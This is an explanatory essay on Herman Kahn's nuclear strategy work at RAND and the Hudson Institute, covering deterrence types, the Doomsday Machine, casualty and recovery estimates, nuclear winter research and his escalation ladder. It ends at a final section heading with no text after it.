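# Herman Kahn on nuclear war and the future: his work at RAND and the Hudson Institute, and its influence

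## Who was Herman Kahn, and why did he study how a nuclear war could be survived?

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was an American physicist and military strategist who studied what would happen if deterrence failed: how a nuclear war might start, how many people it would kill, and what the survivors could do afterwards. He began this work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, funded largely by the Air Force. From 1961 he continued it at the Hudson Institute, which he helped to found and where he later turned to long-range forecasting. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) made him famous and, to many readers, notorious. Kahn's reason for studying survival was partly humane, since a war might come whether anyone wanted it or not. It was also strategic, because he thought a country that could not survive a nuclear war would find it hard to protect its allies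 from threats.

### RAND, the hydrogen bomb and systems analysis

RAND began at the end of the Second World War as an Army Air Forces project under contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. Its purpose, according to RAND's *Our History*, was to keep the civilian scientists who had helped to win the war. Its first report, in May 1946, was a design for a satellite. RAND became a separate corporation on 14 May 1948, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* records that the Ford Foundation helped RAND raise $1 million in working capital by lending it money and guaranteeing a bank loan. Kahn joined RAND in 1948. He had a physics degree from the University of California, Los Angeles, and a master's from the California Institute of Technology, where he had given up a doctorate for lack of money.

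The military problem changed quickly after that. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a hydrogen bomb in 1953, during Kahn's early years at RAND (*Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*, Times Higher Education). A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, draws much of its energy from fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Kahn thought this was a difference in kind, because an attack with the new bombs raised the question of whether a country would continue at all, and not just how much of it was gone. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States in about half an hour. American bombers on open airfields might be destroyed before they could take off. RAND's analysts had been working on this danger, and they helped the Air Force make sure its bombers could survive a surprise attack and hit back.

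RAND's method for such problems was systems analysis. Hoag (1956), in *An Introduction to Systems Analysis*, defined it for visiting Air Force officers as a systematic study of a problem of choice in which the analyst makes each step explicit wherever possible. Systems analysis grew out of wartime operations research, in which scientists had worked out how many ships to put in a convoy or how high a bomber should fly. Those scientists knew the equipment, the enemy and the objective, but Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a text from a RAND course for the Air Force, warned that the systems analyst often knows none of these. The analyst must design forces for circumstances five to fifteen years away and sometimes decide what the forces are for.

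Nobody in the 1950s had relevant experience to rely on. Officers faced new weapons every few years, whereas Admiral Nelson could spend a lifetime mastering ships that hardly changed. Analysts could instead offer what Kahn and Mann called a "considered opinion". It differs from a hunch in that others can check the reasoning, which usually includes numbers. Kahn and Mann admitted that at its worst it can be a long rationalisation of a prejudice.

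### From the lectures to the Hudson Institute

By the late 1950s Kahn was advising the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal civil defence office and the Gaither Committee, a panel that reported to President Eisenhower in 1957 on protecting the country from nuclear attack. He wanted a large programme of civil defence, meaning shelters, evacuation, stockpiles and other non-military measures to protect people and the economy in war. Eisenhower refused to pay for one. RAND was also wary, since spending on shelters would leave less money for its main client. In 1959 Kahn took leave and made his case to the public in lectures full of figures and black jokes. In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of quotations for the Hudson Institute, Wohlstetter (2010) traces *On Thermonuclear War* to twelve hours of these lectures at Princeton. Kahn's book ran to more than 600 pages and sold 30,000 copies.

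Kahn and RAND parted after the controversy that followed. On 20 July 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute at Croton-on-Hudson, New York, with two lawyers, Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. Its first major contract, from the Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense, paid it to work on a policy that Kahn had been urging on the government. In 1968 the General Accounting Office, the government's auditor, described one of Hudson's civil defence studies as a rehash of old ideas.

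| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Kahn joins RAND |
| 1959 | He lectures on nuclear war at Princeton |
| 1960 | *On Thermonuclear War* |
| 1961 | He co-founds the Hudson Institute |
| 1962 | *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, a shorter book for general readers |
| 1965 | *On Escalation*, on how crises grow into wars |
| 1967 | *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts, with Anthony Wiener |
| 1983 | Kahn dies, aged 61 |

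### Three kinds of deterrence

Kahn was arguing against the belief, which he met as often among experts as among laymen, that any nuclear war would destroy both sides and that this alone would prevent one. In the 1955 Mainau Declaration, fifty-two Nobel laureates had told all nations to renounce force or "cease to exist". Kahn objected in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960, reissued in 2017) that this phrase did not distinguish attackers from defenders, or countries at war from neutrals on the other side of the world. He did not think the signatories were foolish, and wrote that many of them could defend the claim with calculations, while people who believed a country could recover would often have trouble documenting their own case.

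A milder version, which Kahn called Minimum Deterrence, held that no sane government would attack a country that owned enough hydrogen bombs. He complained that its supporters cared little whether the bombers were on alert, the radar had gaps or the missiles worked. An attacker would study those things and choose the attack that suited him best.

His main tool was a distinction between the acts that a country might want to deter. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, set out three kinds, which he numbered:

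- Type 1 deterrence is the deterrence of a direct attack on one's own country.
- Type 2 deterrence uses the threat of strategic attack, meaning a strike by long-range nuclear forces on the enemy's homeland, to prevent extreme provocations short of a direct attack, such as an invasion of Western Europe.
- Type 3 deterrence prevents lesser provocations by making them unprofitable, through limited responses that may be military or not.

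If the United States and the Soviet Union can each destroy the other, whoever strikes first, a Soviet leader considering an attack on American cities must expect the Americans, with little left to lose, to fire back. Type 1 deterrence, which is meant to prevent such an attack, therefore holds. But if he puts pressure on an American ally instead, the United States is still intact, and it could carry out a nuclear threat only by starting the war itself and then losing its own population to the Soviet reply. No president would choose that over the loss of a distant city or province, and the Soviet leader knows it. The threat therefore becomes less credible as mutual destruction becomes more certain. Kahn compared this situation to a nonaggression treaty guaranteed by nearly 200 million American hostages.

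The contrast between a direct attack and pressure on an ally is one of degree. Kahn saw that even after a direct attack, a president whose anger had cooled might find little point in revenge. But an attacker would be risking his country by counting on that restraint, whereas someone putting pressure on an ally could stop at any moment.

Kahn also did not expect limited forces to fill the gap alone. He wanted more of them, but two sides that respond to each other's moves tend to escalate, and he asked what would limit the enemy's response if no larger threat backed the smaller one.

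### Berlin

In an extract that *Air Force Magazine* printed in 1960, Kahn applied the argument to West Berlin, which American, British and French troops held deep inside communist East Germany. He imagined a crisis two or three years ahead, in which the United States has excellent Type 1 deterrence but has done nothing about Type 2 and has few forces for a limited war. The Soviet Union gradually tightens its grip on the city. American diplomats hint at a violent response but dare not specify it, because no specific threat would be believable. Soviet leaders had already said that they would kill any soldiers the Americans sent and burn any tanks, and that rockets aimed at American cities ruled out a general war. Kahn concluded that if violence and defeat were the only choices, Washington would probably accept some face-saving way of losing Berlin.

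Kahn thought the Americans had a better option. They could refuse the face-saving formula and force the Soviet Union to humiliate them in public. The shock would draw the NATO allies closer together and push American defence spending to about $100 billion a year, roughly double its level, to pay for large conventional forces, civil defence and a believable ability to start a war if the humiliation were repeated. The Soviet Union would have gained Berlin but strengthened its enemies everywhere else, much as it had in Korea. The threat was believable because carrying it out would be expensive but not suicidal. It would protect Berlin only if Soviet leaders foresaw the reaction and the Americans believed they could afford it.

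The crisis came sooner than Kahn expected. In August 1961 East Germany walled off West Berlin, and the United States left the wall standing. Kahn wrote the next year that fear of escalation was part of the reason, which fits his account of how threats fail over local issues. West Berlin stayed in Western hands for the rest of the Cold War, without anything like the civil defence he recommended. That counts against the more pessimistic half of his forecast, but it is not decisive. American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones in 1961, so the crisis was a poor test of what happens when each side can destroy the other.

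### The Doomsday Machine

Kahn illustrated the problem with relying on mutual destruction by imagining a weapon that would guarantee it. His description, which *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), is of a device that costs perhaps $10 billion and can only destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground, and a computer connects it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the device goes off. Apart from possible programming errors, it looks like the ideal Type 1 deterrent, because an attack would automatically kill the attacker.

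Kahn then extended the idea to lesser offences. A "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" would contain a criminal code for the Soviet Union and blow up the world if the Soviets broke any part of it. The Soviet Union would hurry to build one too, and each code would presumably begin by forbidding the other side's machine.

Kahn rejected both devices. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, hard to set off by accident and controllable, among other things, and a Doomsday Machine fails badly on control. If deterrence breaks down even once, the machine kills everyone, and no one can intervene. Putting a few officials in charge of the switch would not help much, because no country would pay billions to give them that power over the world. He had once worried that some colonel would hear of the machine and order one, but to his surprise, everyone he asked found it unacceptable.

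Kahn needed that agreement for his last example, the "Homicide Pact Machine", under which a Soviet attack leads automatically to the destruction of both countries. The pact has many of the Doomsday Machine's faults in a less extreme form, and it was close to what many people in 1960 thought existing policy was. Kahn noted drily that practical men preferred being killed by the other side's weapons to being killed by their own. A reader who finds the Doomsday Machine monstrous has to explain why the pact is tolerable. Kahn thought the pact was the more dangerous idea because people had stopped finding it strange.

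Stanley Kubrick, who had read Kahn's book, gave the Soviets a Doomsday Machine in his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), and many people came to think that Kahn had recommended building one. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, recalls that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had built one or ever would. Ellsberg came to disagree, and titled his own book about the real arsenals *The Doomsday Machine*.

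### Survival as bargaining power

If fear of annihilation makes a threat to defend an ally hard to believe, then reducing the expected damage should make the threat credible again. Kahn therefore included shelters and recovery plans in his strategy. *Its only 20 million killed …* (Lewis, 2004) quotes his estimate in *On Thermonuclear War* that military and non-military measures together might hold American casualties to between 2 and 20 million, instead of 50 to 100 million. Kahn wrote that Soviet leaders might feel almost free to do as they liked at the higher figure, but would have to be careful at the lower one. The editors of *Air Force Magazine* summarized his position as a call for the ability to fight a war, win it and recover. The extract itself contains the phrase "fighting and surviving wars".

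Kahn also saw preparation as insurance in case deterrence failed. He listed four ways a war could begin: by accident, by miscalculation, by deliberate choice, or through the action of a third country. Deterrence works mainly against deliberate choice. If war began in one of the other ways, shelters would save lives whether or not they had helped in bargaining.

The bargaining argument is weaker than the insurance argument, which does not depend on it. In 1981, two later strategists, Keith Payne and Colin Gray, also settled on 20 million deaths as the level at which American threats would become credible, and Lewis asks what is special about that number. Kahn gives no reason in the passage why a Soviet leader would believe that a president would risk 20 million lives for Berlin but not 50 million.

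A deeper difficulty follows from Kahn's own claim that Soviet leaders were most likely to strike if they thought an American strike was coming. An American ability to start a nuclear war and survive it, built up to protect allies, would give them reason to think so in any serious crisis. Kahn's remedy was to make American forces so hard to destroy that Washington could safely wait, and Moscow, knowing this, could wait too. This would do more to reassure a Soviet leader who feared a panicked American strike than one who feared a calculated strike, and Type 2 deterrence depends on Soviet leaders fearing a calculated strike.

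### Arms control

Kahn favoured arms control, and he treated it and national defence as a single problem in *National Defense and Arms Control* (1961), a talk he gave to the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in February 1961. This would have surprised readers who knew him from the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the mid-1960s a writer in The New York Review of Books presented him, half in jest, as Dr. Strangelove and the lord of the Doomsday Machine.

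In the 1960 extract Kahn judged it very unlikely that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for several decades. As weapons grew more powerful and more varied, he thought, the risk of unauthorised or irresponsible use would become unacceptable unless the two powers reached at least unspoken agreements on which weapons to have and how to use them. The spread of nuclear weapons to smaller states added to the danger. He did not see money as the obstacle, since the United States could match Soviet spending. In 1962 he estimated that the international balance would last "a small number of decades".

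Kahn wanted arms control to make dangerous incidents rarer and less likely to lead to war, and to limit the damage if war came. He was ready to take great risks for arms control because he thought an uncontrolled arms race was probably riskier. He also wanted every nuclear power to accept weaker forces and higher running costs if that made accidents less likely.

Kahn dismissed total disarmament because any of the nuclear powers could hide hundreds of bombs and would gain an enormous advantage if the agreement collapsed. He thought even a poor world government might be better than an uncontrolled arms race, but he saw no practical way to create one in the 1960s. He therefore gave *On Thermonuclear War* the modest aim of "avoiding disaster and buying time". He also thought that a stable balance would at first need a massive military effort on both sides, and that Soviet leaders would make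 agreements only with an opponent who looked too capable to bully.

Kahn's support for no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, is hard to reconcile with his other positions. He supported the policy in his last book on nuclear war, published in 1984, and the Rising Powers Initiative's *Kahn, Herman* reports that he had advocated it for more than twenty years, or since the early 1960s. Yet in 1960 he had argued that the United States must be able to threaten credibly to start a war in defence of its allies. A government that kept a no-first-use promise could make that threat only with conventional forces.

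## How did Kahn estimate deaths and recovery, and were the estimates sound?

Kahn argued that being able to survive a nuclear war gave a country bargaining power. His argument depended on the factual claim that preparation could change how many Americans a nuclear war killed and how quickly the rest recovered. He summarized this claim in a table in *On Thermonuclear War*, headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". The table described a country's condition after a nuclear war by two numbers, the deaths and the time needed to recover.

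| Dead | Economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 5 million | 2 years |
| 10 million | 5 years |
| 20 million | 10 years |
| 40 million | 20 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
| 160 million | 100 years |

The dead are Americans, out of a population of about 180 million. Kahn used these outcomes to persuade readers that 80 million deaths would be far worse than 40 million, not to predict any of them. He argued that a government whose neglect raised the toll from 40 million to 80 million would have added a second disaster almost as big as the first. A sympathetic Hoover Institution summary of the book quotes the same idea, that "disasters come in very different sizes".

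The recovery times in the second column are harder to defend. Dividing deaths by years of recovery gives between 1.6 and 2.5 million deaths per year in every row, so recovery time rises almost in proportion to deaths. The economy recovers fully in every row, even the last, where only about one American in nine survives and recovery takes a century. Such round and regular figures look like illustrations of a principle rather than the output of a model.

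Stanley Kubrick borrowed the heading for *Dr. Strangelove*, in which General Turgidson asks the president to choose between "two admittedly regrettable, but nevertheless distinguishable, postwar environments", one with 20 million dead and the other with 150 million. The general's folder gives its targets in "megadeaths", or millions of deaths. That word does not appear in *On Thermonuclear War*, though people often credit Kahn with it. Kahn said in 1982 that he knew of no analyst who used it, and that "the peace people" used it because they believed analysts did.

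### Two countries, one of which rebuilds the other

Much of the evidence came from a study of civil defence that Kahn led at RAND. About twenty professionals worked on it for an average of four months each, and RAND paid for it from its own funds. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), like Kahn's book, gives insurance and bargaining power as the two reasons for civil defence. Kahn explained the results to Congress in June 1959. His testimony and a longer written statement are in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959).

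Kahn began by dividing the United States into two imaginary countries. The A country was the 50 to 100 largest cities, and the B country was everything else, from smaller cities to farmland. If a Soviet attack wiped out the A country, the B country would still have well over 100 million people and a great deal of wealth. His team estimated that it could support itself and rebuild the A country in about ten years.

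Kahn argued that the B country would carry on after a nuclear war, as a nation does after losing a large trading partner. He was answering people who compared a society to a body, which dies if it loses one vital organ. He pointed out that before the First World War many experts had wrongly expected wars to be short because they thought nations could not live without trade. The team expected that, with reasonable preparations, the economy would regain half its prewar level within a year and all of it in five to fifteen years. After the first year, output per person would probably stay above the level of the 1930s.

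Kahn told the committee that he had "no faith" in the ten-year figure. He said that nobody knew how to make such a calculation and that he could not tell whether his own was optimistic or pessimistic.

Kahn also pointed to the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War. It had lost about a tenth of its people and, by its own account, a third of its wealth, and Kahn reckoned that it had recovered by 1951. This shows that a large industrial country can replace a great deal of lost capital. But the Soviet losses came over four years, the government kept working throughout, factories beyond the front kept producing, and allies sent supplies. A country that lost its main cities in a day would have few of these advantages.

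### Shelters and the $500 million programme

Kahn (1958), in *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, proposed that the government start with about $500 million. In the version he gave Congress, the largest item was $150 million to find and label existing buildings that would protect people from fallout (the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion scatters downwind) and to stock them with radios, buckets and perhaps candy bars. Another $100 million would buy radiation meters, and $75 million would go to evacuation, damage control and decontamination, including the first steps towards a part-time force of 200,000 trained people. Research and planning would get less than $200 million, roughly what the country spent to develop one interceptor aircraft.

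Kahn thought that some of these inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives. He opposed immediately starting the $25 billion shelter system that some people were urging, because the government did not yet know what to build. He expected larger but still moderate programmes, combined with reasonable military defences, to protect half the population with high confidence through the 1960s, another quarter with medium confidence and the last quarter with low confidence.

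The precision of Kahn's estimates is misleading, as he half admitted. He described his dollar figures as "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments" and said he would defend them as a citizen and taxpayer but lacked the documentation to do so as an analyst. Wohlstetter quotes his general argument that numbers are the only way to communicate even an intuition accurately, although they can make it look more certain than it is. That is a fair reason to express a guess as a number, but doing so doesn't make the guess more reliable.

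Kahn's estimates also applied only for a limited time. He expected the cost of bare national survival to rise from about a billion dollars or less in the early 1960s to tens of billions in the early 1970s, with less reliable results. He told the committee that nobody knew whether a country could survive a war thirty years later at any price.

### Radiation and contaminated food

Kahn expected people to spend long periods in shelters during the first three months, while fallout was most dangerous. After that, the main worry was contaminated food. Fallout contains radioactive strontium-90, which the body stores in bone as if it were calcium and which can cause cancer there. By peacetime standards, much American farmland would be unusable. Kahn therefore proposed new standards, under which the people least at risk would eat the most contaminated food.

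| Grade | Strontium-90 compared with grade A | Who would eat it |
|---|---|---|
| A | – | Children and pregnant women |
| B | 10 times as much | Anyone who could pay a high price |
| C | 100 times as much | Everyone, but mainly adults |
| D | 1,000 times as much | People over 40 or 50 |

Kahn justified giving grade D food to older people on the grounds that they absorb little strontium and that bone cancer takes twenty or thirty years to develop, so most of them would die of something else first. He estimated that eating grade C food would shorten a life by less than a year on average. Across 100 million people, a loss of even half a year each would total 50 million years of life.

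He wanted the government to print the standards before any war, since people would not trust rules announced during one. An official at the Atomic Energy Commission asked him how much more grade B food would cost than grade C. Kahn guessed five or ten cents a quart, and the official replied that the difference would have to be at least $50. Kahn took the point seriously and told the committee that the country would not recover quickly if people refused food with about as much strontium as grade B. His estimate of the recovery time therefore depended on a guess about whether frightened parents and shoppers would accept such food.

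Kahn's estimate of genetic damage was sounder. He expected the damage to last perhaps a thousand years but to add only a fraction to the normal number of birth defects in any one generation. Long-running studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear increase in hereditary disease, which suggests he did not badly underestimate the danger.

### One disaster at a time

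Kahn asked beneath the table of postwar states whether the survivors would envy the dead, and answered no. He wrote that there would be much more tragedy than before, but that it would not rule out "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants". He told the committee more bluntly that if a third of Americans died and nothing else happened, the others would not commit suicide, but would bury their dead and mourn, and then life would go on.

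The words "and nothing else happened" are important because Kahn's team had considered three misfortunes separately: fallout across the country with no other damage, the destruction of the largest cities after everyone had left them, and the death of a third of the population. The team thought the country could survive each of these. A real war would combine them, and Kahn admitted that the combined effect was a very important question that his team had "never even looked at". He believed, "moderately strongly", that the combination would not be decisive in an attack of the size the committee was studying, but he was certain that it would matter in a larger one.

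The effects could compound. A farmer in the B country needs fuel from refineries, and many refineries are in or near large cities. Repair crews need food before they can restore the fuel supply, and heavy fallout limits the hours they can work outdoors. In his two-country model, Kahn adds up the wealth that survives, but an economy with plenty of wealth can still stop if it lacks a few essential goods.

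Later analysts gave these connections more weight. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report for Congress, treats the effects nobody can calculate as at least as important as those analysts try to measure. Its chapter on recuperation, also available from Atomic Archive, partly supports Kahn by allowing that a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances. But it makes recovery depend on whether the survivors could organise themselves, and warns that they would be disproportionately rural and short of key skills. A Cato Institute paper goes further and argues that strategic planners have greatly understated the damage to industrial society by leaving out its economic, social and political effects.

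Kahn gave these matters some attention. He asked for research on postwar economic stabilisation and wanted some of his trained reservists to help keep government running. In his written statement he conceded that the uncertainties were large enough "to raise the question of sheer survival", which is hard to reconcile with a table in which every row ends in recovery.

Kahn's estimate of 50 to 100 million immediate deaths in an unprepared United States looks more reasonable. The National Security Archive describes an official study of a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1961 with 553 nuclear weapons, which estimated 50 million American deaths. The United States never built the defences Kahn wanted, so nobody can say whether they would have reduced deaths to his lower estimate of 2 to 20 million.

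### Smoke, cold and famine

Kahn warned the committee that calculations like his were more likely to be too low than too high, because they left out any effect the analysts had overlooked. The largest such effect turned out to be smoke. At the same hearings, Pentagon physicist Frank Shelton described smoke rising over the Hiroshima firestorm, which burned for about six hours, but he was worried about people in shelters. It took another two decades for scientists to study how smoke from many burning cities would affect the climate.

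In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of wars involving several thousand megatons of explosive power. They calculated that soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere and could lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C, an effect they called nuclear winter. Their model was simple and left out the moderating effect of the oceans. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that later large studies softened the most extreme predictions but confirmed that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling.

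Newer climate models suggest that the danger remains, although arsenals have shrunk. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that 150 million tonnes of soot from an American–Russian war would cool the planet by 7 to 8 °C for several years. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people each country could feed after a nuclear war. In the smallest war they considered, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of roughly Hiroshima size, killing 27 million people directly and leaving about 255 million without food two years later. In the largest, 4,400 weapons kill 360 million people directly, and more than 5 billion starve.

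These famine figures are not forecasts either. The review *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out that Xia's team assumed international trade in food would stop. If exporters went on selling, fewer people might starve. But the review also notes that the loss of industry would reduce supplies of fertiliser and pesticides, which would cut harvests further than the cold alone. Firstpost's *What happens if nuclear war strikes?* describes a 2025 study in which a Penn State team tested the effect on crops in more detail. Across the same range of soot, the team found that world maize production would fall by 7 per cent in the mildest case and 80 per cent in the worst.

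All these studies assume a quantity of soot high in the atmosphere, and the main dispute is whether soot would rise that high. Soot can stay aloft for years if it gets above the weather, but rain removes it within weeks lower down. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires themselves in a war between India and Pakistan. They found that the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier researchers had assumed, but that nearly all of it stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. Robock and two colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too soon.

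Ross notes that university scientists usually find severe effects while scientists at the weapons laboratories usually doubt them, and he attributes much of the doubt to the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons. His explanation may account for why the dispute has lasted, but it doesn't show how high the smoke would rise.

Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee proposed four war scenarios for researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest is less than half the size of Xia's, partly because the committee thought it more realistic for a country to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The committee did no modelling and did not estimate deaths, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It found some of the greatest uncertainty in how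 much of a modern city would burn, what the fires would emit, and how people would respond. To reduce this uncertainty, it recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

The science is unresolved, but it still casts doubt on Kahn's recovery model, in which the B country can rebuild because its farms and towns escape the attack. If burning cities put enough soot above the weather, those farms would fail too, and evacuating the cities would not prevent it. Fires in Soviet cities could harm American harvests even if no bomb fell on the United States. Kahn's model remains plausible for a war that largely spares cities, or if the Los Alamos team is right about where the smoke goes. But in the war he described to Congress, the largest cities burn, and nobody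 can now assume that an undamaged countryside would be there to rebuild them.

### The objection to counting the dead

Kahn's most famous critic, the mathematician and editor James R. Newman, called *On Thermonuclear War* "a moral tract on mass murder: how to plan it, how to commit it" in *Scientific American* in March 1961. He wondered whether Kahn really existed, since no one could think like this. Newman objected that Kahn had made the killing of millions into an ordinary management problem, with better and worse solutions, when a decent person ought to reject the whole exercise outright.

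Kahn asked the magazine for space to reply. The editor, Dennis Flanagan, refused, saying he would rather think about how to prevent nuclear war. The reply grew into *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). Kahn began it with the trade in girls for brothels in Victorian England, which he thought had lasted so long partly because respectable people would not discuss it. He argued that nuclear war was the same kind of danger and that refusing to look at it protected nobody. He was tempted to ask critics of the "icy rationality" of places like RAND, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?"

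This is a good answer to the charge that counting deaths is wrong in itself. A government choosing between two policies needs to know if one would leave 20 million more people dead. Even some of Kahn's opponents came to agree that people had to look at what nuclear war would do. Schell (1982) wrote *The Fate of the Earth* in support of the movement against nuclear weapons, yet he described their effects in detail and complained that leaders confused the ruin of the warring countries with the end of civilisation or of mankind. He thought that people might escape the hell of nuclear war only by "descending into this hell in imagination".

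But Kahn also wanted his numbers to support Type 2 deterrence, the threat to start a nuclear war in defence of allies. Kahn had written in 1960 that it was "close to irresponsible" to feel uneasy about being able to start and fight such wars. A doctor who estimates deaths from an epidemic is not also threatening to begin one. Newman could accept every word about Victorian taboos and still object to that use of the figures, and the defence of thinking does not touch his objection. (Whether rehearsing a limited nuclear war makes one more likely is a separate question, which belongs with Kahn's scenarios.)

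Kahn's table has no column for Soviet citizens or for people in countries that took no part in the war. He did care about the second group, and Wohlstetter quotes his warning against threatening the many people who "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world". Most of the people who starve in the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled live in countries that nobody attacked.

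## How did Kahn's scenarios work, and how well did he forecast the year 2000?

Kahn's table of postwar states describes the aftermath of a nuclear war. He wrote scenarios to study how a war might start, spread or stop. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, quoted in Galison's (2014) *The Future of Scenarios*, he wrote that a scenario comes from trying to describe "in more or less detail some hypothetical sequence of events". The events might be a crisis that turns into a war, or a nuclear exchange that somebody manages to end. Kahn was most interested in the branching points, where a different decision would have changed what happened next. He could find a scenario useful without thinking it likely.

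Kahn thought analysts needed scenarios because nobody had fought a thermonuclear war, and hardly anyone had lived through the kind of crisis that might lead to one.

### From war games to scenarios

Scenarios grew out of war games, in which players hear a situation and act out their decisions. In one of Kahn's examples, a nuclear weapon explodes at an American bomber base near Mobile, Alabama, and kills 50,000 people. The president learns that the location of the explosion is consistent with an accident or sabotage, and that the bomb was probably not an enemy's. The players must decide what he does next. In a written scenario, the analyst makes the moves for both sides. This is quicker than a game, but there is no opponent who might do something the analyst had not thought of.

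Kahn and his colleagues at RAND began using scenarios for planning in the 1950s. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, compares them to the plot synopsis of a play or film. He credits them with convincing the Air Force that a war with the Soviet Union could start in several ways and have several outcomes, some much better than others.

Kahn claimed five advantages for scenarios:

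1. They dramatise possibilities that leaders might otherwise overlook, and so give them a chance to plan.
2. They force the analyst to deal with details and with how events affect one another.
3. They can include psychology, politics and the personalities of leaders, which a mathematical model leaves out.
4. They bring out principles and questions that are easy to miss in the confusion of real events.
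5. They let the analyst work out how past and present crises, such as Suez or Berlin, could have ended differently.

Kahn applied the last idea broadly. His ten historical and legendary examples included Pearl Harbor, the Munich agreement and Camlann, King Arthur's last battle. Kahn used Camlann as a story about accidental war. In the legend, a knight at a truce meeting draws his sword to kill a snake, and the two armies take it as the signal to attack.

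### Khrushchev and the general

Kahn used one scenario to test a plan for a Soviet surprise attack. A general tells the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that if he presses three hundred buttons, the country has a good chance of escaping unharmed, a small chance of moderate damage and no chance of suffering as much as it did in the Second World War. Khrushchev objects that the Americans are on fifteen-minute alert, so a single spy or defector could ruin the plan. The general replies that he has kept Ukrainians out of the force because some of them hold a grudge against Khrushchev. All his officers have wives and children, and they know that if they fire early they will be shot and their families punished.

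Khrushchev still doesn't like it. He imagines telephoning an officer with the order to fire. The officer asks him to repeat it, then complains that the line is bad and he keeps hearing the word "fire". Khrushchev threatens to have him boiled in oil. The officer says he heard that time that the order is not to fire, and thanks him.

The general's odds depend on things he can count or test, such as missiles, targets and warning time, but also on three hundred frightened people obeying orders at the same moment. If each officer had a 99 per cent chance of firing and acted independently of the others, all three hundred would fire only about one time in twenty. The general's precaution makes matters worse, because an officer who expects to lose his family if he fires by mistake has good reason to ask for the order again while the fifteen minutes run out.

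Kahn knew about this problem before he wrote the dialogue. Wohlstetter notes that *On Thermonuclear War* lists unreliable discipline among the difficulties of planning an attack, along with poor data, leaks and weapons that work less well in the field. The dialogue makes the problem hard for an analyst to forget, but no peacetime test would show what number to put on it.

It is not evidence about real Soviet officers, though. Galison finds that nuclear scenarios regularly use caricature, along with apocalypse and very specific detail. The detail can mislead, because it makes a story easier to believe even though each addition makes that exact story less likely to happen.

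### The escalation ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn tried to describe the whole range of possible crises with what he called an escalation ladder, a sequence of 44 steps from a minor dispute to all-out nuclear war. In *Herman Kahn* (2009), the arms control expert Michael Krepon quotes Kahn's description of the ladder as "a generalized (or abstract) scenario". Unlike the Khrushchev dialogue, which follows one course of events, the ladder lists steps that many different crises might pass through.

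| Rung | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ostensible crisis | Neither side takes the other's demands seriously |
| 9 | Dramatic military confrontation | The two sides face each other openly, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
| 15 | Barely nuclear war | Someone uses a nuclear weapon for the first time |
| 17 | Limited evacuation | Governments start moving people out of cities |
| 39 | Slow-motion countercity war | The two sides destroy each other's cities a few at a time |
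| 44 | Spasm or insensate war | A country fires everything it has |

Six thresholds divide the ladder's rungs into seven groups. A Harvard Crimson review (1965) described the ladder as a model of the levels of violence at which countries can negotiate, threaten and fight. Most rungs are nuclear. The historian Lawrence Freedman, cited in Prospect, counted almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons after the first use at rung 15.

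Kahn described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". Either side could usually win a limited conflict by making a greater effort, provided the other did not match it. He thought fear that the other side would overreact held countries back more than the drawbacks of the next step itself. He wrote that there were many routes from a small crisis to a general war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed".

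The ladder works only if both sides recognise the same rungs. Krepon argues that Kahn and other writers on escalation relied too heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce after the first nuclear explosion. They also assumed that Soviet commanders would respect the rungs, and Krepon says evidence from after the Cold War proved them badly mistaken. Kahn saw some of the problems himself and devoted a chapter of *On Escalation* to the metaphor's defects.

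Analysts still use the ladder. A 2022 article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review compared it with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and found that the build-up and the first months of the war followed the lower rungs closely. This match provides little evidence about the upper rungs, and almost any invasion would fit the lower ones, because most wars begin with political pressure, threats and shows of force.

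### Did Kahn make nuclear war seem ordinary?

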